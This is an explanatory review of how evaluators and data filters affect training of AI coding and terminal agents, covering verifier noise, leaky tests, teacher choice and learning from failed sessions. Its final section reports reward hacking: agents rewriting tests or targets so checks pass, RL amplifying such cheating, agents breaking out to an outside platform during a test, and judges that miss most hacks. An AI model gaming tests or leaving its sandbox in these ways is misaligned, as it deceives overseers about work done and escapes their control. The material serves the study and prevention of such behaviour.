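In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) report that training still works with a surprising amount of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they had a set probability of reversing the test results for all of the model's attempts at it together. The score is mainly the share of tests passed. The last column gives each run's improvement over the untrained model's score of 0.487, as a share of the clean run's improvement.

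| Results reversed | $t-f$ | Best score | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 | 27% |

The score of 0.599 with half of the results reversed is weak evidence that a model can learn from a useless evaluator, because most of that score was there before training. The researchers also never reversed the reward's penalty for answers without a proper code block, so the model could still learn the format. There were only 90 validation problems, and using the best score from each run tends to overstate performance.

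Reversing a whole group is also a mild error. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, but the next update on the same problem will probably go in the right direction again. Reversing the results of individual attempts scrambles the ranking within the group. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of individual attempts, the best score was 0.864, lower than with 30% of whole groups reversed, though that figure comes from just two runs.

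How much evaluator error training can withstand also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although $t-f$ is still 0.4 at that level and, according to the theory, learning should only slow down. In another study, random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. An improvement over the starting score therefore doesn't show that the evaluator was informative, and the comparison with correct rewards matters at least as much.

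Real judges' errors aren't random. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's best score represented about half of the clean improvement, and the score had fallen to 0.652 by the end of training. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the good work, but the smaller one had lower precision. Each result comes from a single run.

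A judge whose rejections are reliable can still be a poor source of reward. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured the share of wrong answers that different evaluators catch. Public code tests caught 82% to 91%, checks on the constraints of logic puzzles caught 35% to 56%, and a language model checking answers to olympiad problems caught 9% to 13%. That model rarely rejected a correct answer, but because it missed most of the wrong ones, its $t-f$ can be no higher than 0.13.

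### Why systematic errors are worse

Two evaluators with the same error rates can do very different damage to the training data, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. A random error can affect any session, but a systematic error recurs whenever a session has a particular feature, such as one wrong method or an unusual format.

The evaluator from the first worked example accepts 180 of 200 good sessions and 80 of 800 bad ones. Suppose that in 80 of the bad sessions the agent deletes the century rule. If the evaluator's errors are random, it accepts about 8 of those, and they make up 3% of the training set. If it instead accepts all 80 and no other bad sessions, precision is 69% as before, but 31% of the training set contains the same wrong repair.

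In reinforcement learning, an evaluator can even reverse the training signal by rewarding that mistake more often than a good attempt. This evaluator has $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, well above the threshold, yet it rewards deleting the century rule every time and a good attempt only 90% of the time. The value of $f$ doesn't reveal this because it is an average over all bad attempts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on arithmetic problems, where they could control exactly which answers the evaluator got wrong. With a perfect evaluator, their models' success rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final success rate.

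Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the evaluator accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, the models soon produced almost nothing but answers it accepted, and they stopped improving. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors in only one direction. That evaluator made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse, so a low error rate before training doesn't guarantee a good model. The cause was probably that the reward now pushed the models steadily towards answers that were too high or too low.

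Systematic false negatives were less destructive, but they changed the models' behavior. In an extreme test, the evaluator rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic, but later than it otherwise would have.

### Leaky test suites

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and another project has written about a hundred more for each. Some wrong programs pass the original tests every time but fail the extra ones.

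Zhang registered the main comparison in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, one with the original tests as its reward and the other with the extra tests. Zhang repeated this five times and scored both copies with extra tests on 292 new problems.

The copy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training but scored only 0.20 points lower on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. But that limit was generous, because training improved the models by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. Even a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of that improvement.

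The false positives didn't become more common as training went on. Zhang found no increase in two other small models either, even over 800 steps, although the test on one of them could have missed a modest rise. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. In 12% to 14% of the groups with any pass, every pass was false, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups. But the untrained models already made most of these errors, and the errors varied too much for a model to easily learn a general trick from them. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

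The average effect was small, but the errors were spread unevenly across problems. On problems that Zhang had identified as leaky before training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Zhang then examined all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and confirmed that 48% were real bugs. In most of the rest, the extra tests were at fault.

This concentration makes the problem easier to fix. Zhang found the leaky problems by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and running both sets of tests. Repairing the tests of the worst 18 problems would remove about half of the false positives. The repair matters more if a developer uses the same tests for rejection sampling, where the student would copy the wrong programs directly, than it does in reinforcement learning, where the loss was small.

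The SWE-Gym audit found a similar pattern in a larger model and on longer tasks. At least 26% of the 1,854 different patches that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of those wrong patches made no detectable difference to the trained agent. Correcting false negatives, where tests reject valid fixes, did help. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, which they produced mostly by replacing tasks with false negatives. Over three runs, agents trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain, because those tasks rarely produce a difference in reward to learn from. The harm came from flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, where the reward depended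 on matching details missing from the task description.

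## Does filtering produce better agents, and do rejected sessions still teach?

An evaluator is worth using only if student models improve more from training on the sessions it accepts than on the ones it rejects. Some earlier results suggest that they do, since the ByteDance rubrics, INTERLOCK's investigating judge and the Trajectory Quality Score each improved a student model by a few percentage points. But other researchers have found that filtering made no difference, that the strongest solver produced the least useful training sessions, and that training on failed sessions helped almost as much as training on successful ones. Many of these comparisons also changed things other than the filter.

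### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To test a filter, researchers train two copies of the same model, one on the filtered sessions and one on a comparison set, and give both the same final test. The difference in scores shows the filter's effect only if the training recipe, the tasks and the amount of data are also the same. The tasks and the amount of data are the hardest to keep equal, because filtering changes both.

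Suppose a teacher attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, ten times each, and passes 90% of the easy attempts and 10% of the hard ones. Half of the 2,000 sessions come from hard tasks, but a filter that keeps only passing sessions leaves 900 easy sessions and 100 hard ones. If a student trained on those 1,000 sessions does badly on a hard benchmark, it may have had too few hard examples or too little data, so the result wouldn't show that failed sessions are good training material.

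A researcher can avoid both problems by taking the same number of sessions from each task for both training sets. But if the sessions in one set are twice as long, its student trains on twice as much text. Matching the total text instead gives the other student more sessions, and probably more tasks. Either choice leaves a difference between the sets, so a careful study reports the number of sessions and the amount of text in each.

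The test should also be independent of the filter. Han used the filter's own score to select the Gold set, so the set could easily appear to confirm the filter.

### Choosing among sessions that passed

Wu and colleagues used ClawTrack's process score to choose among sessions that had reached the right result. Strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, produced about 20,000 sessions on three existing sets of agent tasks. From these, the researchers built two training sets, one with 5,000 correct sessions drawn at random and the other with the 5,000 correct sessions that had the highest process scores, all at least 0.65. They trained three Qwen3 models on each set with the same settings, then gave each trained model three attempts at each of 229 ClawTrack tasks.

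| Student | Training sessions | Tasks passed at least once | Average outcome score | Average process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 26 | 0.285 | 0.202 |
| 14B | Random | 34 | 0.326 | 0.247 |
| 14B | Highest process scores | 44 | 0.410 | 0.372 |
| 30B | None | 44 | 0.439 | 0.311 |
| 30B | Random | 57 | 0.479 | 0.363 |
| 30B | Highest process scores | 73 | 0.569 | 0.517 |
| 80B | None | 52 | 0.505 | 0.348 |
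| 80B | Random | 67 | 0.551 | 0.407 |
| 80B | Highest process scores | 86 | 0.637 | 0.569 |

Wu and colleagues give no unit for the number of passes, but it is almost certainly a count of tasks. If it were a percentage, 86 would beat Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate of 76.4% on the same tasks, even though Opus had much higher average scores. As a count, this means the filter added 10, 16 and 19 passed tasks, or 4 to 8 percentage points.

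The pass count is partly circular, because a pass requires a process score of at least 0.60 from the same kind of grader that selected the data. The outcome score is a better test, and it rose by 0.08 to 0.09 at every size, about twice the gain from training on random sessions. Students trained on filtered sessions therefore got better results as well as better process scores.

The two sets had the same number of sessions, but Wu and colleagues don't report whether they had the same mix of tasks, teachers and lengths. A difference could matter because WildClawBench, one source of the sessions, also supplied some of the tasks that ClawTrack adapted for its test. A filter that happened to keep more WildClawBench sessions would have given its students more relevant practice. This is still among the better evidence for filtering, since the gain appears at three sizes and the comparison set had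 already passed an outcome check. The scoring added about 21% to the input tokens used in running the agents.

### Filtering on behavior, outcome or both

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to train other language models. Each agent receives a small untuned model, a target benchmark, a graphics processor and a time limit, and must raise the model's score on the benchmark.

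The researchers collected sessions from stronger models and applied two filters. The behavior filter removed sessions with known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without checking what had gone wrong, or never submitting a final model in the right format. The outcome filter removed sessions whose final model had not measurably improved. After both filters, 324 sessions remained.

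To compare the filters, Gao and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested each copy in 12 settings (three small models, each with four benchmarks). A score of 0 means the agent's model was no better than the untuned one, and 100 means it matched the developer's own tuned version.

| Filter | Overall | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Tool calls (BFCL) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Python (HumanEval) | Settings improved |
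|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 30.66 | 0.00 | 46.23 | 47.50 | 28.90 | 7 of 12 |
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 4.12 | 32.62 | 39.88 | 27.89 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 53.29 | 0.00 | 95.05 | 69.49 | 48.62 | 9 of 12 |

The model scored 5.80 before training. Using both filters together worked far better than using either alone, which suggests that they catch different faults. Du and colleagues' execution and judge filters in HyperTool also seemed to catch different faults.

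The size of the gap is less certain. More than half of the difference between the combined filter and the behavior filter comes from tool calls, which account for only three settings. The number of settings where the agent made any improvement barely changed. Gao and colleagues don't say how many sessions each single filter kept. They also didn't train a student on unfiltered sessions, so the experiment can't show whether one filter alone is better than none.

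In Gao and colleagues' study, the outcome filter changed the difficulty of the data. The training tasks included many hard mathematics problems, but the teachers' sessions on them rarely produced a measurable improvement, so the filter removed most of those sessions. Gao and colleagues say this is why their finished agent was weak on AIME 2025.

Preventing bad sessions can complement filtering. When the researchers added instructions warning the teachers about common mistakes, the share of sessions that survived filtering rose from 42% to 56%. In samples of 100 sessions, the number that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3.

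### A filter with almost nothing to remove

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, found almost no difference between training on filtered and unfiltered data. Their benchmark imitates an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions that resemble different eras of web design. The teacher, GPT-5, followed plans that people had corrected and succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks. The researchers trained three small student models with and without the 11 failures.

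| Student | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 38.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27.5% | 28.1% |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that the students are robust to failed sessions, but failures made up only 1.4% of the data. Each difference in the table amounts to less than one of the roughly 100 goals in the test. Even if failed sessions did serious harm, this experiment would probably not detect it. The result shows that a developer with a very reliable teacher can skip the filter, but it provides little evidence about a teacher that fails half the time.

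In a small trial from the same project, GPT-5 as the teacher succeeded only 60% to 70% of the time without the corrected plans. Ishmam and Marino point out that such a teacher may do better on some versions of a website than on others, so keeping only successful sessions would leave the student with too few examples of the difficult versions.

Such an imbalance can have a large effect. Qwen-3 4B solved 18.8% of the tasks on the fifth version of the sites before training, 9.7% after training on the first version alone, and 31.0% after training on the first five versions together, though in the last case it also had more sessions to learn from.

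### The strongest solver was the worst teacher

A filter that selects sessions only by whether they pass treats all passing sessions as equally good. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they are by comparing four teachers on the same tasks. Its system, Terminal-Lego, turns questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. It keeps a task only if a reference solution passes the tests in a container.

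The researchers took 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved and used one passing session per task from each teacher. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's sessions, then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the scores over three attempts. The teachers and students all used the same surrounding software.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Turns per session | 8B student | 32B student |
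|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best solver but the worst teacher for both student sizes, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst solver and the best teacher. With 89 tasks and three attempts, the difference between two 32B students has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the middle of the ranking is uncertain. The gap between the first and last teachers is more convincing because it appears at both student sizes.

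The comparison holds the tasks and the number of sessions constant, but DeepSeek's students trained on almost twice as many turns as Claude's. Yang and colleagues ran two experiments that help rule out length as the explanation.

In one experiment, DeepSeek attempted 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and the researchers trained student models on either the shortest or the longest successful session for each task. The longest sessions averaged 12.2 turns, compared with 8.9 for the shortest, and contained more errors and recoveries. Students trained on the longest sessions did slightly worse. The 32B model scored 12.7%, compared with 13.9% when trained on the shortest.

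In the other, the researchers kept only the 1,700 tasks where no teacher's session contained an error message. DeepSeek was still the best teacher. Its 32B student scored 19.1%, compared with 10.5% for Claude's. Those 1,700 DeepSeek sessions contain about 9,200 turns. Claude's full set of 8,100 sessions contains about 31,000, but the student trained on it scored only 15.4%. More training text therefore can't explain why DeepSeek taught better.

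### Looking before acting

Yang and colleagues' explanation is that DeepSeek looks at files and folders before changing them and checks the result afterwards, while Claude often goes straight to the solution. A student that copies a short, confident session learns the answer but doesn't see how to find it. To measure the first of these habits, they define the Targeted Observation Ratio:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in A : \text{an earlier observation in } O \text{ concerns the same path as } a\}|}{|A|}$$

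Here $A$ is the set of commands in a session that change or run something, and $O$ is the set of commands that only read information, such as those that list a folder or print a file. In the calendar example, an edit to the file containing the leap-year rule counts as supported if the agent had already opened that file or listed its folder. Looking at an unrelated folder first doesn't count as support.

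The ratio was 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. The 32B students' scores follow the same order, but with only four teachers that could be a coincidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can't show whether the agent needed the observation or reasoned correctly from it.

They therefore tested the habit more directly by masking the turns in which DeepSeek only gathered information. Those turns stayed in the student's context, but the student wasn't trained to produce them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%.

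This masking also removed 40% of the turns from the loss, so some of the drop could come from having fewer turns to learn from. A second experiment controlled for this by masking the same number of turns in three different ways.

| Turns masked | 32B student |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Observations unrelated to a later action | 19.7% |
| Random observations | 19.1% |
| Observations related to a later action | 17.2% |

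The order fits the theory, but the gap between the last two rows is only about five attempts out of 267.

An experiment that changed one teacher's habits gives more persuasive evidence. Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the environment thoroughly before writing anything, then collected new sessions on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's ratio rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the score of the 32B student trained on its sessions rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. Claude also solved 95.4% of the Terminal-Lego tasks, up from 88.7%. Most of its disadvantage as a teacher therefore seems to have come from its default way of working, which a developer can change with two sentences in the instructions.

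The ratio was less useful as a filter. From DeepSeek's five attempts at each of the hard tasks, the researchers built three training sets of 1,100 sessions covering the same tasks. They selected sessions with high ratios for the first, low ratios for the second and at random for the third. The 32B students trained on these sets scored 14.6%, 11.8% and 13.8%, respectively. The high-ratio set beat the random one by about two attempts out of 267. As with the Trajectory Quality Score, the evidence supports avoiding the worst passing sessions more than seeking out the best.

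These tasks are also short, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, which may have made it easier for Claude to solve them without looking around. The ranking of teachers could differ on longer tasks written by another author.

### What a student learns from failure

Yang and colleagues also trained students on 2,500 failed DeepSeek sessions. The 32B student scored 16.1%, slightly above the 15.4% it scored when trained on 8,100 passing Claude sessions. The 8B student scored only 3.5%, compared with 5.6% when trained on the Claude sessions and 2.5% with no training.

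The 32B result compares two teachers as well as failure with success, and its 0.7-point difference amounts to only about two attempts. A comparison within DeepSeek's sessions is more informative. Training on its 1,700 error-free passing sessions brought the 32B student to 19.1% and the 8B student to 7.9%, both well above the results from 2,500 failures. The passing sessions covered different and probably easier tasks, so this comparison is also confounded, but it suggests that success still mattered when the teacher was the same.

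The 32B result does show how much a model can learn from failed sessions. The student scored 3.4% before training, and training on sessions that never reached a correct solution raised its score by almost 13 points.

Slinko and colleagues found the same with coding agents. They took 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed sessions from the SWE-smith collection, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on various combinations of them, and ran each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

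| Training sessions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passing | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passing, and 5,000 failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all sessions | 29.4% |

Failed sessions produced about 90% of the improvement that passing sessions did. The figures for failed sessions alone are averages over three training runs without masking and two with masking.

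Slinko and colleagues say a student learns two things from a stronger teacher: how to reason and use tools better, and which choices lead to a solution. In their account, failed sessions demonstrate only the first. When they labelled 20 failed sessions by hand, at most 24% of the steps were mistakes. The rest were useful or harmless steps, such as finding the relevant files or running a test.

### Keeping failed sessions without copying their mistakes

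In a failed session, Slinko and colleagues' method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, masks the steps that a critic model labels as harmful. The critic reads the session once, without the pass/fail result, and labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful.

Masking the mistakes keeps the whole session in the record, including any recovery. Cutting each session off at its first mistake would be simpler, but it would also remove the recovery. Deleting the mistakes from the middle would leave the agent reacting to things no longer in the record.

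The critic, Claude Sonnet 4, cost $660 for 5,000 sessions and marked 7.1% of the steps in failed sessions as harmful. Its detection rate was low, and on the hand-labelled sessions, people had also marked only 60% of the steps it called harmful. Any benefit therefore comes from a rather inaccurate evaluator.

The main result is a gain from 30.9% with ordinary rejection sampling to 32.2% with the masked set. But the masked set has 10,000 sessions and the ordinary one 5,000, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of data. It therefore doesn't show that 5,000 masked failures help as much as 5,000 more successes would. The result is still relevant to a developer who has already paid for the failures and can use them at little extra cost.

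Comparing the mixed sets with and without masking is fairer, because they contain the same 10,000 sessions. Masking the failures raised the score from 28.5% to 32.2%, a surprisingly large gain from removing less than 4% of the steps. Other results suggest that chance contributed to it. Adding 5,000 successes to the unmasked failures did not seem to improve the score, although successes alone did better than failures alone. Masking the successful sessions too lowered the score to 29.4%. The critic may have removed useful steps, but variation between training runs could also explain the drop. In Slinko and colleagues' tests, two students trained identically except for the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average, almost as much as the headline gain.

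The researchers repeated the training on failed sessions alone, so it gives the best-supported estimate of masking's effect. Masking raised the score by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8), which is a small but probably real effect.

Another way to keep failures is to filter on something other than the final test. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,535 long terminal tasks and collected two sessions for each from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They kept 2,852 of the 3,070 sessions, or 93%. In a random sample of 100 tasks, the model passed only half the time, so more than a third of the kept sessions probably failed their tests. Sessions averaged 53 turns, which is long enough for an agent to investigate, build and check most of a solution properly and still fail because of one requirement.

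Much of the quality control happens before any session exists. An agent that took no part in building the task attempts it first, and the system checks whether any of the work has accidentally been done already. If the agent is supposed to write a function that the files already contain, the system rebuilds the task without that function. Like the instruction to Claude, this is meant to make exploration and checking necessary, so that the sessions contain them.

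Training Qwen3.5-27B on these sessions raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. A set with many failures can therefore produce a strong agent, even when the student is already capable. Zou and colleagues did not report training a student on the passing sessions alone, so it is unclear whether the failures helped.

### Choosing sessions for a particular student

Training on Yang and colleagues' failed sessions raised the 32B student's score by almost 13 points and the 8B student's by one. Both students used the same sessions, so a quality score that depends only on the session can't capture that difference.

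*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a session is reliable from whether it suits a particular student model. Its system creates office, programming and data tasks in which a simulated user can change the files or requirements while the agent is working. A filter first checks whether a session is reliable enough to learn from, including whether the record is complete and the result holds up. A second stage selects from the remaining sessions for a particular student. A session might pass the filter and still be a poor choice for a student that can already do the task, or for one that can't yet follow it.

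The three resulting models scored 4.1 to 8.7 points higher than the models they started from, averaged over six benchmarks. The training also included reinforcement learning and, for some models, a further stage of learning from a teacher, so these gains don't show how much the selection contributed.

### Why the results differ

Much of the benefit of training on failed sessions probably comes from the teacher's habits. Both experiments that trained on failures alone used teachers much stronger than their students. The students scored 7.0% or less before training, so they could learn something about commands, files and tests from almost any competent session. A weak model's failures may contain little worth copying. In the Qwen2.5-72B study, where teacher and student were the same model, many of the sessions that ran too long were loops.

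Student size also seems to matter for failed sessions, though the evidence comes from one pair of models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more capable student can pick out the useful routine from an imperfect session. Size made less difference for filtering among passing sessions, where ClawTrack's filter raised the outcome score by nearly the same amount in the 14B, 30B and 80B students.

Whether a developer should discard sessions depends on whether sessions or training time are in short supply. Wu and colleagues had 20,000 sessions and trained on 5,000, so they could be selective without training on fewer sessions. A developer with only a few thousand sessions gives up more by discarding half of them. In Han's experiments with a 7B student model, doubling the data reduced the loss far more than ranking it did.

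Outcome filters remove hard tasks, which seems to have hurt RSI-Dojo's agent on competition mathematics. But hard tasks aren't always better for training. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, 1,100 randomly chosen passing sessions on hard tasks brought the 32B student to 13.8%, while the 1,700 error-free sessions brought it to 19.1%, even though the two sets probably had a similar total number of turns.

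Many of the differences are no larger than the noise. Slinko and colleagues found that two test runs of the same model could differ by up to 4.8 points on a 500-task benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and Gao and colleagues' comparison has only 12 settings.

A more decisive experiment would use tasks that the same teacher sometimes passes and sometimes fails. For each task, one student would train on a passing session and another on a failed session of similar length. Researchers would repeat the training several times with students of more than one size. None of these studies ran such an experiment, although most large collections already contain the sessions needed.

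## What happens when training teaches the agent to satisfy its evaluator?

An evaluator's false positive rate can rise during training even if nobody changes the evaluator. When the evaluator accepts a bad session, training on it makes the agent slightly more likely to produce another like it. If many of the accepted bad sessions share a trick that the agent can learn, the agent starts using that trick more often. Reward hacking means getting a high score from an evaluator without doing the task as intended. In the calendar example, an agent could make every test pass by deleting the test for the year 1900 and leaving the rule broken.

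### How hard a filter pushes

Filtering changes which sessions are likely, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of that change. For an original distribution $P$ and a new distribution $Q$ over sessions $x$, it is

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on sessions that are rare under $P$.

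Suppose an evaluator accepts a share $q$ of a teacher's sessions. The rejected sessions now have probability zero, so each accepted session becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before. The logarithm in the formula is then the same for every accepted session, and the sum reduces to

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \ln \frac{1}{q} = -\ln q$$

The Qwen2.5-72B study kept 9% of its attempts, which is a shift of 2.4. Fisher-R1 kept 84%, a shift of about 0.2. (The formula assumes that the evaluator always gives the same verdict on the same session. Random verdicts make the shift smaller.)

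The factor $1/q$, where $q$ is the fraction of sessions kept, also limits the harm one round of filtering can do. If one session in 10,000 contains a hack, a filter that keeps 9% of sessions can raise that share to at most one in 900.

Repeated rounds of filtering and training remove the limit. Suppose a developer keeps the better-scoring half of the sessions, trains a student to reproduce that half exactly, samples new sessions from the student, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, the student produces only sessions that would have been in the top 0.1% at the start, a shift of 6.9. Real students copy less exactly, but reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure, and each update acts as a new round. The pressure stops only when every attempt gets the same score.

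This pressure does no harm while the score tracks quality. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when it tracks quality only roughly. They treated one large reward model (a model that scores answers) as the true standard, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then selected answers with the smaller models. As selection became stricter, the true score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, it approximately followed

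$$\text{true score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D(Q \,\|\, P)}$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how well the imitation works at the start, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly it breaks down. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and any further selection makes the answers worse. In practice, the developer can't tell where that peak is, because the score they see keeps rising.

### How hacks get into filtered data

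Newer experiments use tasks where a program can compute the true result. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the player must combine several numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it may edit both. It can find the right expression, rewrite the test so that anything passes, or change the target to an easier one. The reward depends on whether the test passes and on the format of the answer, but the researchers also check each answer against the original problem, so they know exactly how often the model cheats.

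Researchers collected about 16,000 sessions from the model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated without being asked to, and 1.2% of the kept sessions were hacks. The filter removed very few sessions, and it let these hacks through because a rewritten test and a correct answer both produce a pass.

Reinforcement learning then made these rare hacks common. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat this way, but when it was fine-tuned on the filtered sessions before the same reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96% of the problems. Qwen3-8B changed in a similar way, while Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

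Fine-tuning could have changed the models in other ways, so the most informative run is the one in which Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. The run used one model in a very simple environment, but the cheating there can be traced to fewer than 200 sessions.

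The student also seems to have learned its method of cheating from those sessions. It cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating without fine-tuning changed the target.

The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge identified as written only to satisfy those tests rose from 3% to 38%. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated settings.

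### Three layers of defense

*IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes how the developers protect the training data for an open-weight command-line agent. Before an agent starts, they remove anything that gives away the solution. A project's version history may contain the fix the agent is supposed to write, so they delete the history after the task's starting point. They also store hidden evaluation data separately.

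While the agent works, software checks its commands and blocks attempts to fetch existing solutions or hidden tests. The agent receives a message that the action is forbidden and can continue the task. The rest of the session remains usable, but the record still contains the blocked attempt. A developer who keeps the session should probably mask that step, or the student will learn to try the same thing.

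After the session, IQuest Research uses fixed rules and a model judge with a rubric to check the commands, the tool results and the submitted work. It excludes confirmed hacks from training, can flag doubtful cases for further review, and turns the hacks it finds into new blocking rules. It doesn't report how many hacks each layer stops.

The network restrictions matter because agents do not always stay within the task's files. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions unchecked reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the break-in.

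### How well can a judge find a hack?

The audit has to catch whatever the other layers miss, and current judges are not good at it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the task, the agent's session and the official result, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model was right 36% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and flagging 62.5% of the honest agents as cheating. That is worse than guessing, so the test probably included many hacks that look innocent and many honest sessions that look suspicious.

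The session record omits facts that would settle whether the agent hacked its evaluator, such as which files the evaluator read and where the score came from. BenchShield records these facts from outside the agent's environment. Using them, it correctly judged 96% of the 126 runs on which it reached a verdict. It abstained on another 18, and if those count as errors, its accuracy is 84%. The test replayed known hacks, which may be easier to recognize than new ones.

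Zheng and colleagues also studied 314 public sessions that human reviewers had confirmed as containing hacks. Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the session, and the median first success at 76%. A judge that reads only the beginning and end of a session would miss many of these hacks.

HackBench, introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), measures whether a judge can find the exact commands that make up a hack. It contains 169 sessions in which agents do machine learning research. The median session has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of bad commands is one. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an average F1 of 65. About 30% of the commands it flagged were not part of a hack, and it missed about 27% of the bad ones.

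Finding the exact command is harder than deciding whether to discard a session, but a developer needs to find it to mask the hack and keep the rest of the session. HackBench can't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent, because every session in it contains a hack. In 128 of the sessions, a model added the hack to the record of an honest session. The other 41 hacks occurred naturally, but researchers found them by screening sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benchmark leaves out any that this model missed.

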